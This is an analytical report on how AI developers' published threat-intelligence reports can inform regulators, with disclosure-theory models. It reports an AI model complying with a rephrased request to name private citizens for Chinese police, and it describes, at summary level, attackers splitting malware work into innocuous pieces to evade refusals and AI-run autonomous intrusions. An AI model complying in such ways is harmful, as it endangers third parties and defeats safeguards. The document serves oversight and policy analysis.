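# AI developers' threat-intelligence reports as signals to regulators

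## What the reports are and who reads them

A threat-intelligence report is an AI developer's published account of malicious use of its models that it found and stopped. Three companies publish such reports as a series: OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). All three are frontier developers, meaning that they train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their reports describe hackers, fraudsters, spyware vendors and state propagandists who used a chatbot or a coding agent in their work. The companies decide which cases to publish and how much detail to give. The readers include legislators and regulators who are deciding how tightly to regulate the companies.

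A short example is OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, published on August 25, 2026. OpenAI had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community with an address in Israel. Its investigators judged that the accounts very likely originated in Russia, because the operators wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue to that. The investigators also checked a sample of 36 articles from the institute's website and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some of them under the wrong author's name. OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, a Brookings Institution ranking of how far an influence operation spreads beyond its own accounts. That rating means the operation appeared on several platforms and showed some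 signs of reaching a real audience.

For hacking cases, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) estimates uplift, which is how much more harm an actor could do with the AI model than without it. Anthropic's investigators look for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation.

Publication is the last step of this work and is optional. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists six stages, beginning with detecting suspicious activity. Later stages include banning accounts and improving safeguards, and the sixth is sharing the findings with governments, partners and the public "when relevant".

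### Four documents that resemble them

A developer usually publishes a system card when it releases a model. The card describes what testers found the model could do and which safeguards the company added. A threat-intelligence report instead describes what people did with the model once they had it.

Anthropic also keeps a page of enforcement statistics. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, the page gives the number of banned accounts, appeals, reports of child sexual abuse material and requests from law enforcement. It does not describe individual cases. Threat reports do, but they can leave out basic figures. OpenAI wrote several pages about the Burke Institute case without saying how many accounts it had banned.

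A vulnerability notice alerts a software maker to a flaw so that the maker can repair it before attackers use it. One investigation can lead to both a notice and a threat report. The May 2026 issue of the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes criminals who planned to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular system-administration tool. Google worked with the tool's maker to disclose the flaw and did not name the tool in the public report.

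A legally required incident report must reach an authority by a deadline. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act, sets out such requirements. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, a signatory must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the matter, and file a final report within 60 days. It must state the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in them and the root cause. In California, SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", as the law defines them, to the state.

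Nobody sets a deadline for publishing a threat-intelligence report. In September 2026, Anthropic published a single report on activity it had stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, so the oldest cases were about nine months old when the public read them. Authorities may have heard sooner, since Anthropic shared intelligence with them "where appropriate", by its own judgment.

### The three series

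OpenAI began publishing first. The Future of Life Institute dates OpenAI's series to a February 2024 report on state-affiliated hackers. Reports on covert influence operations followed that year, including *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024), which came out in October, a month before the US presidential election. OpenAI published collections of cases in February, June and October 2025, and another, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), in February 2026.

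Since then OpenAI's reports have become shorter and more frequent. In June, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, 2026) described two groups of accounts from China. In August, OpenAI reported on the Burke Institute case and a scam network in Cambodia, which TechRadar covered in *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. The most recent report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (OpenAI, October 8, 2026), describes a Russian operation behind a fake research centre in Latin America and a set of invented journalists run from Iran. Antoniuk (2026) summarised both cases a day later in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

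Anthropic publishes less often and at greater length. It issued reports in March, August and November 2025, then none in the main series for ten months. The November report described a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used Claude to carry out largely autonomous attacks. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that this method had since spread to every class of attacker it investigated. The September report covers seven areas of harm: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Anthropic says the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones.

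Google published its first report, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, in January 2025. Google's later summary, *AI risk and resilience*, says the state-sponsored groups the company was watching at that time had largely failed to bypass the models' safeguards or gain new offensive abilities. By November 5, 2025, when Google published its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, it had found attackers using AI-enabled malware in live operations. Google has since published the tracker roughly quarterly, on February 12, May 11, September 8 and November 16, 2026.

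The November 2026 issue contained the largest claim so far. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google's analysts believe they have found the first intrusion that AI ran from start to finish without human involvement. In the operations that Anthropic had described two months earlier, people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

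Google's series only partly fits the definition of a threat-intelligence report. Its analysts draw on activity they see on Gemini, their own research, and the casework of Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, which investigates break-ins at other organisations. Some cases therefore have no known link to Google's models. For instance, Google inferred that the criminals with the unknown flaw had used some AI model, based on the style of their code, but did not believe it was Gemini. A regulator can learn about attackers from such a case, but not about how well Google polices its own product.

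Several large developers publish few or no threat-intelligence reports. When the Future of Life Institute compared companies in late 2025, it found that Meta reported every quarter on abuse of its social networks but had no such reports on its AI models. xAI, the maker of Grok, spoke of "public transparency" about its risk policies without saying whether it would publish misuse reports. The institute listed no public reports for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Instead, it listed a 2023 Chinese regulation that requires providers of generative AI to remove unlawful content and report it, along with users' misuse, to the authorities, so a company that publishes no reports may still have to report misuse to its government.

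Developers also exchange some information privately. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to tell one another about exploitable flaws, attacks on frontier models and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute could not establish how the companies use the agreement in practice.

### What the developer sees and the regulator does not

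A developer can inspect what its users type and what the model answers, which gives it an unusually close view of wrongdoing. In the June 2026 case, OpenAI read internal work reports that the Chinese operators had asked ChatGPT to draft and polish. In them, the operators explained how they built believable personas on Facebook, how they hoped to avoid detection there, and why they kept backup accounts. A government agency would ordinarily have to know that such documents existed and then use an informant or a court order to get them.

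A regulator cannot directly see how people use a developer's models. It learns of misuse from what developers publish, choose to share privately, or are legally required to report, and from victims, who can rarely tell which model an attacker used or whether the attacker used one at all. If a developer does not look for a certain kind of misuse, the regulator may be unable to tell whether that misuse is absent or just undetected.

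The developer's advantage has limits. Other people can observe what happens outside the chat window. X had apparently suspended some of the accounts in OpenAI's June report before OpenAI's findings could have prompted it, or at least independently of them. Microsoft described one hotel-network technique in July 2026, two months before Anthropic described the same technique in a Russian espionage case. The developer also loses sight of actors who move elsewhere. OpenAI noted in February 2026 that threat actors may use different models at different points in their work. Some run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own machines, where no developer can monitor them. The activity that only the developer can see is therefore just part of AI misuse, but it is the part a regulator most needs to judge whether a company's safeguards work and how much its model contributed to the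 harm.

Economists distinguish between signals, verifiable disclosures and cheap talk. A signal is an action by an informed party that others use to infer something they cannot observe. Publishing a threat report is a signal in this sense, but the same report can support the conclusion that the company is vigilant or that its product is dangerous. A verifiable disclosure is a statement that the sender can withhold but cannot fake, because others can check it. Cheap talk is a statement that the sender can make without giving anything up and that nobody can check.

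One report can contain statements of both kinds. OpenAI's finding about the 34 copies comes close to verifiable disclosure, because anyone can compare the Burke Institute's articles with the originals. OpenAI's judgement that the accounts very likely originated in Russia rests partly on records that only the company holds. Anthropic wrote that it found no malicious cyber activity on its Claude Fable and Mythos models, which an outsider can do very little to check. That statement is closer to cheap talk, although a false one could still seriously harm the company if an employee or a court exposed it. Even if the statement is honest, its value as evidence depends on how hard the company looked.

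### Five audiences

Defenders, the security staff of companies and public bodies, want details they can act on. Anthropic gives them indicators of compromise, which are technical traces they can use to recognise the same intruder on their own networks. A report is most useful to them when it is recent and specific, and they care little whether the case was typical.

Customers want to know that the product is safe to buy, and sometimes which other products to buy. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), a companion post to the company's November 2026 tracker, presents the shift to autonomous attacks together with Google AI Threat Defense, a security offering that uses Gemini. Any of these reports may also lead customers to the less welcome conclusion that the developer's staff can read what users type.

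Rival developers can look for the same actors on their own platforms, which Anthropic names as one of its hopes for the report. But when a developer lists illicit distillation among the harms, alongside fraud and biological misuse, it may be accusing another AI company.

Attackers want to know how they were detected. The operators in OpenAI's June report had studied Facebook's systems closely to stay ahead of enforcement, and people that careful probably read threat reports too. Developers therefore have a good reason to describe their detection methods only vaguely, but a regulator would need to know those methods to judge how well the detection works.

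Legislators and regulators want to know how much harm is occurring, whether the company has it under control and whether a law would help. The companies write with them in mind. The February 2025 issue of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* opens by citing the company's Economic Blueprint, a policy paper, and calls for "common-sense rules". A report's subject can also matter to policy. One of the two Chinese campaigns in the June 2026 issue blamed AI data centres for rising electricity prices. OpenAI, which depends on such data centres, called them a foundation of US technological leadership. It also called the debate about them legitimate and found no evidence that the campaign had spread beyond its own accounts. A legislator could learn about a real foreign operation from the report but overestimate how much foreign operators contribute to local opposition to data centres.

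A regulator will not find the answer to every question in a report written for all these readers. What can an outsider reasonably infer from such a report about the misuse of AI and about the company that wrote it? Which legal reporting duties would allow outsiders to infer more?

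## How a misuse case reaches publication

A misuse case can be lost at any point between the attacker's first prompt and the developer's report. Selection, the series of steps that decides which cases the public sees, makes published cases differ from misuse as a whole. The developer controls most of these steps, but attackers choose which company's model to use, and outsiders sometimes determine where the developer looks.

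### From misuse to detection

Many attackers combine several AI models with ordinary tools, so one developer sees only part of what they do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the full version of its February report, describes one such case. In October 2025 a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign. OpenAI learned only from this second request that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

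OpenAI's later cases have the same gap. ChatGPT produced the social media posts that promoted the International Burke Institute, but not the material on the institute's website, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. Antoniuk reports that the fake research centre in Latin America published mostly original work by local staff, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

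Two developers can also have evidence about different parts of the same operation. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that an influence operation Anthropic had exposed earlier that year belonged to an actor OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. Until then, anyone adding up the two companies' cases would have counted that actor twice.

A case begins when someone notices misuse of a developer's model. Anthropic says its leads come from detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Its investigations of two of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report began with outside tips, one from OpenAI and the other from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. Luck also plays a part, as when a scam network texted its bait to an OpenAI investigator.

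The developer decides which harms its detectors cover and how suspicious a request must be to trigger them, and these choices affect later reports. For example, Anthropic recently launched new classifiers (programs that sort requests into acceptable and suspect ones) to detect work on explosives and weapons. Its next report could contain more weapons cases for that reason alone.

Misuse is hardest to catch when each request looks innocent on its own. OpenAI uses the term "gray zone" for requests such as translating a text or fixing code, which may serve a fraud or an honest business. In a case from Anthropic's September report, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to get around European trade controls through ordinary price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches.

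Other misuse is hard to see because of how the user accesses the model. Some customers use a zero-data-retention service, which means the developer does not keep the content of their requests. One covert platform for virologists used such a service to hide its traffic. Attackers also steal API keys, the codes that let a customer's software call the model, so their activity appears under the customer's name. A hacktivist who attacked European political parties used stolen keys for a month.

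### From investigation to a ban

A developer learns little from a detector's alert until an investigator follows it up, and the developer decides which alerts to investigate. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application on making a virus more dangerous. It also blocked all the related exchanges, so the company could have stopped there, with only a few blocked requests in its records. But the applicants planned to do the work at a military institute, and investigators continued. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it.

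Even a thorough investigation mostly covers how people used the model. Anthropic says its visibility into an influence operation ends when the operation goes live, after which it relies on public reporting and data from other platforms. In a romance scam in Indonesia, the scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure.

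Later evidence can change the assessment. OpenAI placed a Russian operation called Stop News in Category Three of the Breakout Scale, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. The French agency VIGINUM and other researchers then showed that the partnerships were probably fictional, and OpenAI revised the rating a year after publishing it.

Investigators attribute activity to a particular actor only "where the evidence allows", in Anthropic's words, and they state how confident they are. Anthropic had high confidence that an operation against the Muslim Brotherhood traced back to officials of the United Arab Emirates. It had only low confidence that a contractor for Chinese state security had tried to recruit informants among people close to Uyghur fighters in Syria. OpenAI found Korean-language hackers whose habits matched those of known North Korean groups, but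 declined to attribute the case on that basis.

Careless actors are easier to identify. Three Iranian propaganda units hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers but repeatedly told Claude where they worked and what their roles were. Which countries appear in a threat report therefore depends partly on whose operators made mistakes. A developer may also know more than it publishes. Anthropic withheld the countries and institutions in its biological cases because the people involved were working scientists and it did not assert that they meant harm.

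The developer alone decides whether to ban a user. A ban cuts off the user's access to the model and most of the developer's view of the operation, but the operation may continue. The virologists' platform regained access to Claude within days. A consultant in Mali had used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, and the finished system ran on local models, which a ban could not affect.

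The number of bans is also a poor measure of the number of operations. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. A group of Russian freelancers who worked on attack drones had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary jobs.

### Choosing what to publish

Anthropic warns that its September 2026 cases are the "most notable and novel" it has found, not typical misuse. Selecting for novelty leaves out repeated schemes. If a hundred gangs run the same romance scam, the hundredth adds as much harm as the first but leaves nothing new to report.

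OpenAI has published cases for other reasons. In June 2026 it described two Chinese campaigns that had attracted almost no real engagement. OpenAI wrote that they mattered for what they revealed about the operators' intentions, and it connected one of them to a set of fake accounts that had spread false claims about OpenAI itself. A case's inclusion in a report is therefore not evidence that it did much harm.

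In an October 2025 report, OpenAI said it had "disrupted and reported" over 40 networks since February 2024. That total excludes networks the company disrupted but never wrote about. OpenAI also described the report's chapter on China as a selection of its disruptions and a "limited snapshot".

### The arithmetic of a published count

The whole process fits into one line:

published cases = operations × detection rate × investigation rate × publication rate

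The detection rate is the share of all operations on the developer's models that the developer notices. The investigation rate is the share of detected operations that it examines closely enough to describe, and the publication rate is the share of investigated cases that it includes in a report. Attribution and bans have no separate terms because a developer can publish a case without naming the culprit, and it bans the accounts in nearly every case it describes. They matter because they affect the other rates. For instance, a developer may be more likely to publish a case if it can name the culprit.

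Suppose two developers each publish one in ten of the cases they detect, perhaps because they investigate half of them and publish a fifth of those they investigate. The first has 1,000 misuse operations on its models and detects 10 percent of them, so it detects 100 cases and publishes 10. The second has 200 operations and detects 50 percent, so it also detects 100 cases and publishes 10. The two reports look equally alarming or reassuring, but the first developer has missed 900 operations and the second has missed 100.

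If the first developer raises its detection rate from 10 to 20 percent and nothing else changes, it detects 200 operations and publishes 20 cases, twice as many as before. If misuse also falls to 600 operations, the company publishes 12 cases, still two more than before. A newspaper could report that increase as a rise in AI crime, even though misuse had fallen by 40 percent.

Detection and publication rates also differ between kinds of operation, which distorts the mix of published cases as well as their number. If a developer detects 20 percent of 900 crude operations and 5 percent of 100 sophisticated ones, it knows of 180 crude cases and 5 sophisticated ones. If it then publishes 9 of the crude cases and 3 of the sophisticated ones because it finds the sophisticated ones more interesting, they make up a quarter of its report, though sophisticated operations were 10 percent of all operations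 and under 3 percent of detected cases. The report therefore overstates their share. With other rates it could understate it, and a reader who does not know the rates cannot tell which has happened.

### A larger sample: 832 banned accounts

Anthropic has published one dataset that covers more than the selected case studies but not all misuse. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. For each one, the team summarised the activity, extracted the attacker's methods and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that hackers use. This gave 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's tactics.

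The most common uses were building malware, getting it past defences and collecting data from compromised machines. Spreading through a network was rare:

| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 56% |
| Disabling or weakening defences | 55% |
| Moving from one machine to others inside a network | 6.5% |

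In most of the cyber operations in its September 2026 report, Anthropic found that AI had directly carried out or coordinated the attack. One group went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Someone who read only these cases would picture AI moving from machine to machine on its own, but of the 832 accounts, 560 used Claude to develop malware and only 54 used it to move through a network. Some of this difference may reflect a real change over time, because the two publications overlap only from December 2025 to March 2026. But Anthropic picked the cases because they were notable, so they would probably have differed from ordinary ones in any period.

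The dataset and the case studies are useful for different things. The autonomous espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 received the study's highest possible risk score. It used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many. The attackers stood out because they had Claude chain the techniques together and make decisions along the way. ATT&CK has no category for this, so a table of techniques would not have captured it. A case study was needed to show what made the campaign dangerous, but it cannot show how rare such campaigns are.

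The 832 accounts are still a sample of detected cases. Guru and colleagues call them "just a subset" of the accounts that Anthropic investigated and banned, and do not give the total. They chose accounts with enough detail to map onto ATT&CK, which probably left out people the company caught after a few requests. An attacker using a stolen key may have had no account of their own to ban. The study also uses "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably, so a person with 29 accounts could in principle appear 29 times.

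These limits matter most for the study's headline result. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. The score, which runs from 0 to 100, adds together how threatening the actor seems, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Because these parts are added rather than multiplied, working malware with no known victim still gets a substantial score. The increase therefore means that Anthropic found a larger share of accounts worrying, but does not necessarily mean that more attacks succeeded.

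Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase. There were about 50 riskier accounts for every 100 low-risk ones in the first half, and about 128 in the second. By a rough calculation, Anthropic's chance of catching and including a riskier account, relative to a low-risk one, would have had to grow about two and a half times to produce the whole shift with no change in misuse. That is a lot for half a year, so some of the increase is probably real. They also point to a move from building tools to working inside networks the attacker had already entered. This supports their reading, but the evidence comes from the same accounts, and the same improvement in detection could have produced it.

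### What the reports usually leave out

The most obvious omission is the denominator, the total against which a reader judges a count, such as all accounts, investigations or detected cases. OpenAI came close to supplying one in October 2025, when it estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it for scams. OpenAI presented this as good news and gave no count of the scams, but it did say that people check for scams "millions of times a month". If it measured both kinds of use in the same way, these statements imply at least several hundred thousand uses for scams each month, while the same report describes a handful of scam networks.

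Developers do not estimate how many cases they miss. Outside tips offer some evidence, since each may concern an operation that the developer's own systems had not caught, but two tips in nine selected cases are far too few to estimate a rate. These misses are hardest to count among the most careful attackers, who leave the fewest traces.

Time to detection is the interval between the first misuse and when the developer notices it. Reports give only partial information about it. A researcher planning risky experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic wrote that it had disrupted a network of fake news sites "early", before it could build a real audience, but by then the network had already used Claude extensively and published at least 8,913 articles. Neither company publishes its typical delay, which would show whether its monitoring is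 getting faster.

False positives are legitimate users whom the developer blocks or bans by mistake. A detection rate means little without the number of false positives, since a company could catch every attacker by banning everyone. The trade-off between catching attackers and blocking legitimate users is sharpest in biology, where the same question can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic says its newest models restrict a wide range of such questions, but its threat report does not include the number of ordinary scientists they block.

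Developers admit to safeguard failures in individual cases. Anthropic reported that Claude first refused to write a Chinese police report on potential troublemakers, then complied when the user rephrased the request and named ten private citizens for the police to control. In a related case, Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention. The closest figure to a refusal rate covers a single Iranian malware developer. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but did less well when the developer split the work into small, harmless-looking pieces. Even a complete refusal rate could therefore mislead. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that its models had consistently refused outright malicious requests, but in the same report it described a Russian-speaking criminal who obtained malware components from ChatGPT by asking for them separately.

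## When silence is informative: models of voluntary disclosure

A developer that omits its time to detection from a threat report may never have measured it, may fear that attackers would use it, or may be hiding a poor figure. Since the late 1970s, economists have studied what to infer when someone with private information stays silent. Most of their models concern sellers disclosing to buyers or managers disclosing to investors, but the reasoning also applies to a company disclosing to officials who may regulate it.

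### How unravelling works

Suppose a firm's quality is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. For an AI developer, quality could mean how well it controls misuse. The firm knows its number and can either prove it at no cost or say nothing, but it cannot lie. It wants the reader's estimate of its quality to be as high as possible.

If every firm stayed silent, the reader would estimate each firm's quality at the average, 0.5. Any firm above 0.5 would then gain by proving its quality, so those firms disclose. That leaves the silent firms between 0 and 0.5, and the reader lowers the estimate for them to 0.25. Firms between 0.25 and 0.5 then gain by disclosing, which lowers the estimate for the rest to 0.125, and so on until only a firm at the bottom has no reason to disclose. This process, in which readers treat silence as bad news until nearly every firm discloses, is called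 unravelling.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) showed that the argument also covers vague statements. Suppose a seller labels a box "at least six apples" and the law forbids false labels. Buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, readers should take OpenAI's statement that it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks to mean a number just above 40, provided they count more networks as better news.

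This result does not require competition. When many sellers compete, the good ones will fairly obviously set themselves apart, but Grossman found that even a monopolist whose customers will never buy again does best by disclosing everything.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion with a "persuasion game", in which an interested party chooses which facts to show a decision-maker. One of Milgrom's examples is a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator. In the proof, a firm can always disclose everything, so it never accepts an estimate below its true quality. A rational reader's estimates must also be right on average, so if none is too low, none can be too high, and the reader learns every firm's true quality.

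The result depends on several assumptions, all of which fit misuse reports poorly. Readers must be able to check the firm's claims, know that the firm has the information, and think through what its silence implies. Disclosure must cost nothing, and everyone must agree on which news is good.

Milgrom pointed out that the assumption about checking is demanding, because the reader must be able to verify both the facts the firm presents and the statement "I have reported everything I know." A developer would struggle to prove that statement about its misuse cases.

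Milgrom also studied a buyer who can absorb only a few facts. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. If a salesman has 20 test scores and shows a 9, an 8 and a 7, the buyer assumes that the other 17 are 7 or lower. A threat report resembles this game, since nobody could read every case a developer investigates. But the buyer knows that there are 20 scores, while the reader of a threat report usually does not know how many cases the developer had to choose from.

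### When disclosure is costly

Grossman warned that the result fails if disclosure is costly. Robert Verrecchia modeled that case in 1983, and *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) explains his model step by step. In the model, a manager who discloses information loses a fixed amount, for example because competitors can use the information against the firm. An AI developer could incur such a loss by teaching attackers how it detects them or by reminding customers that its staff can read their prompts.

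Take the same firms, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 1, and let disclosure cost each of them c. Firms above some threshold t disclose and the others stay silent. The silent firms lie between 0 and t, so the reader puts them at t/2. A firm exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way:

t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

If c is 0.2, firms disclose only above 0.4. The reader estimates the silent 40 percent at 0.2, which is below average but well above the worst. A firm at 0.39 has fairly good news but withholds it, because disclosing would raise the reader's estimate by only 0.19 and cost 0.2. If the cost is 0.5 or more, no firm discloses. Zhu writes that investors therefore cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or has good news that is not worth the cost of releasing.

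Zhu notes that the cost of disclosure may fall over time, which would lower the threshold and could explain why some firms report late. This may account for some of the delay in threat reports, because a description of a detection method is less useful to attackers once the developer has replaced the method. But Zhu also suggests that a manager may hold back bad news in the hope that good news will arrive to offset it.

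*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) reports that Verrecchia later showed that the threshold for disclosure falls as information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information does a firm more damage. If this holds for AI developers, they should be more willing to publish a case when they are confident about what happened, and readers should expect to see fewer uncertain cases.

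Firms also disclose more when they differ more from one another. If quality ranged from 0 to 2 and disclosure still cost 0.2, the threshold would stay at 0.4, but only 20 percent of firms would fall below it. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Random Disclosure Costs*. They also show that a disclosure cost does not always stop unravelling, contrary to common belief. In one of their examples, extreme outcomes are so common that the average firm below any threshold in the lower half of the range is a full unit worse than the firm at the threshold. The firm at the threshold would gain a full unit by disclosing, so a cost of less than one unit does not deter it. An AI developer faces similar pressure to disclose if a regulator thinks its silence might be hiding a catastrophe.

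An additional developer does not always give regulators more information. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that when verifiable disclosure is costly, one sender's disclosure can reduce another's, at least under some conditions, and that adding a sender can leave the reader worse off. For example, if Google has already described a new kind of attack, Anthropic may see less reason to go to the expense of describing it too.

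### When the firm may have no evidence

Milgrom suggested, but did not pursue, a model in which the buyer does not know how much data the salesman has. Ronald Dye published a model of this kind in 1985, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed it in 1988. Disclosure costs the firm nothing, but the firm may have no evidence, and if so it cannot prove that it has none. A firm with unfavorable evidence can therefore stay silent and look like a firm with nothing to report.

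Let p be the probability that a firm has evidence of its own quality. Firms with evidence disclose it if their quality is above t. Two groups stay silent:

- Firms without evidence make up 1 − p of all firms, and their average quality is 0.5.
- Firms hiding bad evidence make up p × t of all firms, and their average quality is t/2.

The reader's estimate for a silent firm is the weighted average of the two groups. A firm exactly at the threshold is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so the estimate must equal t:

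t = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + pt]

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives a quadratic equation:

pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0

Its positive solution is the threshold:

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

The same algebra gives the share of all firms that stay silent, which is √(1 − p). Three values of p show how much the meaning of silence can change:

| Chance that a firm has evidence | Threshold, and estimate for a silent firm | Share of firms that stay silent | Share of silent firms that are hiding something |
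|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 0.44 | 80% | 20% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 96% | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |

Weak monitoring therefore gives a developer a credible excuse for silence. Suppose a developer has evidence that its control of misuse is poor, at 0.1 on the scale, and does not disclose it. If developers usually have good evidence (p = 96 percent), a regulator will estimate the silent developer's control at 0.17. If they usually have little (p = 36 percent), the estimate rises to 0.44, close to the average for all firms. The excuse is credible in the second case because most silent firms really do lack good evidence.

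A rational reader's estimates average 0.5 whatever the value of p, so any gain for developers with bad evidence lowers the estimates for others. A developer with no evidence receives 0.44 or 0.17 instead of the 0.5 it would get if it could prove it had none.

In the model, the estimate depends on what the reader believes about p, so a developer with bad news gains if outsiders think its monitoring is weaker than it is. A regulator who knows what a developer monitors can interpret its silence more accurately, even without learning of any new cases. For example, before Anthropic introduced its new classifiers for explosives and weapons, a report with no weapons cases could easily have meant that nobody was looking closely. Now the same omission is better evidence that the company found little or chose not to publish what it found. A developer can still plausibly attribute its silence about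 some customers to limited monitoring if it does not keep their requests.

The model treats p as fixed, but a real developer decides how hard to look and may prefer not to look if it expects to find something embarrassing.

### Why firms sometimes publish bad news

Real companies publish news below the threshold, which firms in both models never do. Bertomeu and colleagues examined 19,060 firm-years, each covering one company's earnings in one year, and checked whether managers had issued a forecast. On average, the published forecasts were somewhat better than analysts expected, but they ranged from bad surprises to good ones.

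In their explanation, each firm has its own cost of disclosure, which it knows and investors do not. The earlier models are special cases. If the cost is always zero, the market unravels. If every firm has the same positive cost, the result is Verrecchia's. If each firm's cost is either zero or infinite, the result is the model of Dye and of Jung and Kwon, because a firm with no evidence stays silent just as a firm with an infinite cost does.

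This can lead firms to disclose bad news, as a simple example shows. Suppose disclosure costs half of the firms nothing and the other half 0.4, and quality is again spread evenly between 0 and 1. The reader then estimates a silent firm's quality at about 0.28. Firms with no cost disclose if their quality is above 0.28, and firms with the high cost disclose if it is above 0.68. A below-average firm at 0.3 therefore discloses if it has no cost, while an above-average firm at 0.6 stays silent if it has the high cost. The average cost is 0.2, as in the earlier example, but about 52 percent of firms disclose instead of 60 percent.

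The cost of disclosure can also be negative. A firm may benefit from disclosure apart from its effect on the estimate, or face a penalty for silence, and then it may publish even very bad news. Bertomeu and colleagues estimated an average cost of 1.77 with a standard deviation of 4.04, both measured in standard deviations of the earnings surprise. If costs follow the bell curve they assume, about a third were negative. Silence was only slightly bad news, since the estimated earnings of a silent firm were 0.11 standard deviations below analysts' expectations.

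Threat reports also include cases that reflect badly on the developer, such as those in which Claude complied after first refusing. A developer might publish such a case because journalists already know about it, or because an outside partner who supplied the tip could reveal it. It might withhold a less embarrassing case because publication would endanger an investigation. A regulator who sees an unflattering case should therefore give the company some credit for candour, but should not assume that it has no worse cases.

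The estimates for earnings forecasts rest on the assumption that a firm's disclosure cost is unrelated to its news. Bertomeu and colleagues show that without this assumption, the data are not enough to determine the size of the costs. The assumption would be hard to defend for misuse cases, because disclosing the worst cases often carries the greatest legal and security risks.

### Readers who take silence at face value

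The discussion so far has assumed that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this assumption in a laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. In their game, a sender with private information decided whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then chose an action. The researchers also asked players about their beliefs, to distinguish those who misjudged the other side from those who failed to act on a correct belief.

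Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the game did not fully unravel. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld. Senders' expectations of how receivers would act were accurate on average, and senders who had reason to expect a benefit from withholding withheld more. Receivers acted largely in line with their own beliefs, which suggests that they misunderstood what silence meant and were not merely careless.

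A few trusting readers can keep some firms silent, as the earlier arithmetic shows. Suppose that disclosure is free, every firm has evidence, and each firm cares about readers' average estimate of it. A share n of readers put every silent firm at 0.5, and the rest draw the correct inference from silence. Firms below n/(1 + n) then stay silent. This threshold is 0.2 if a quarter of readers are trusting and one third if half are. The earlier model also gives a threshold of one third when 75 percent of firms have evidence.

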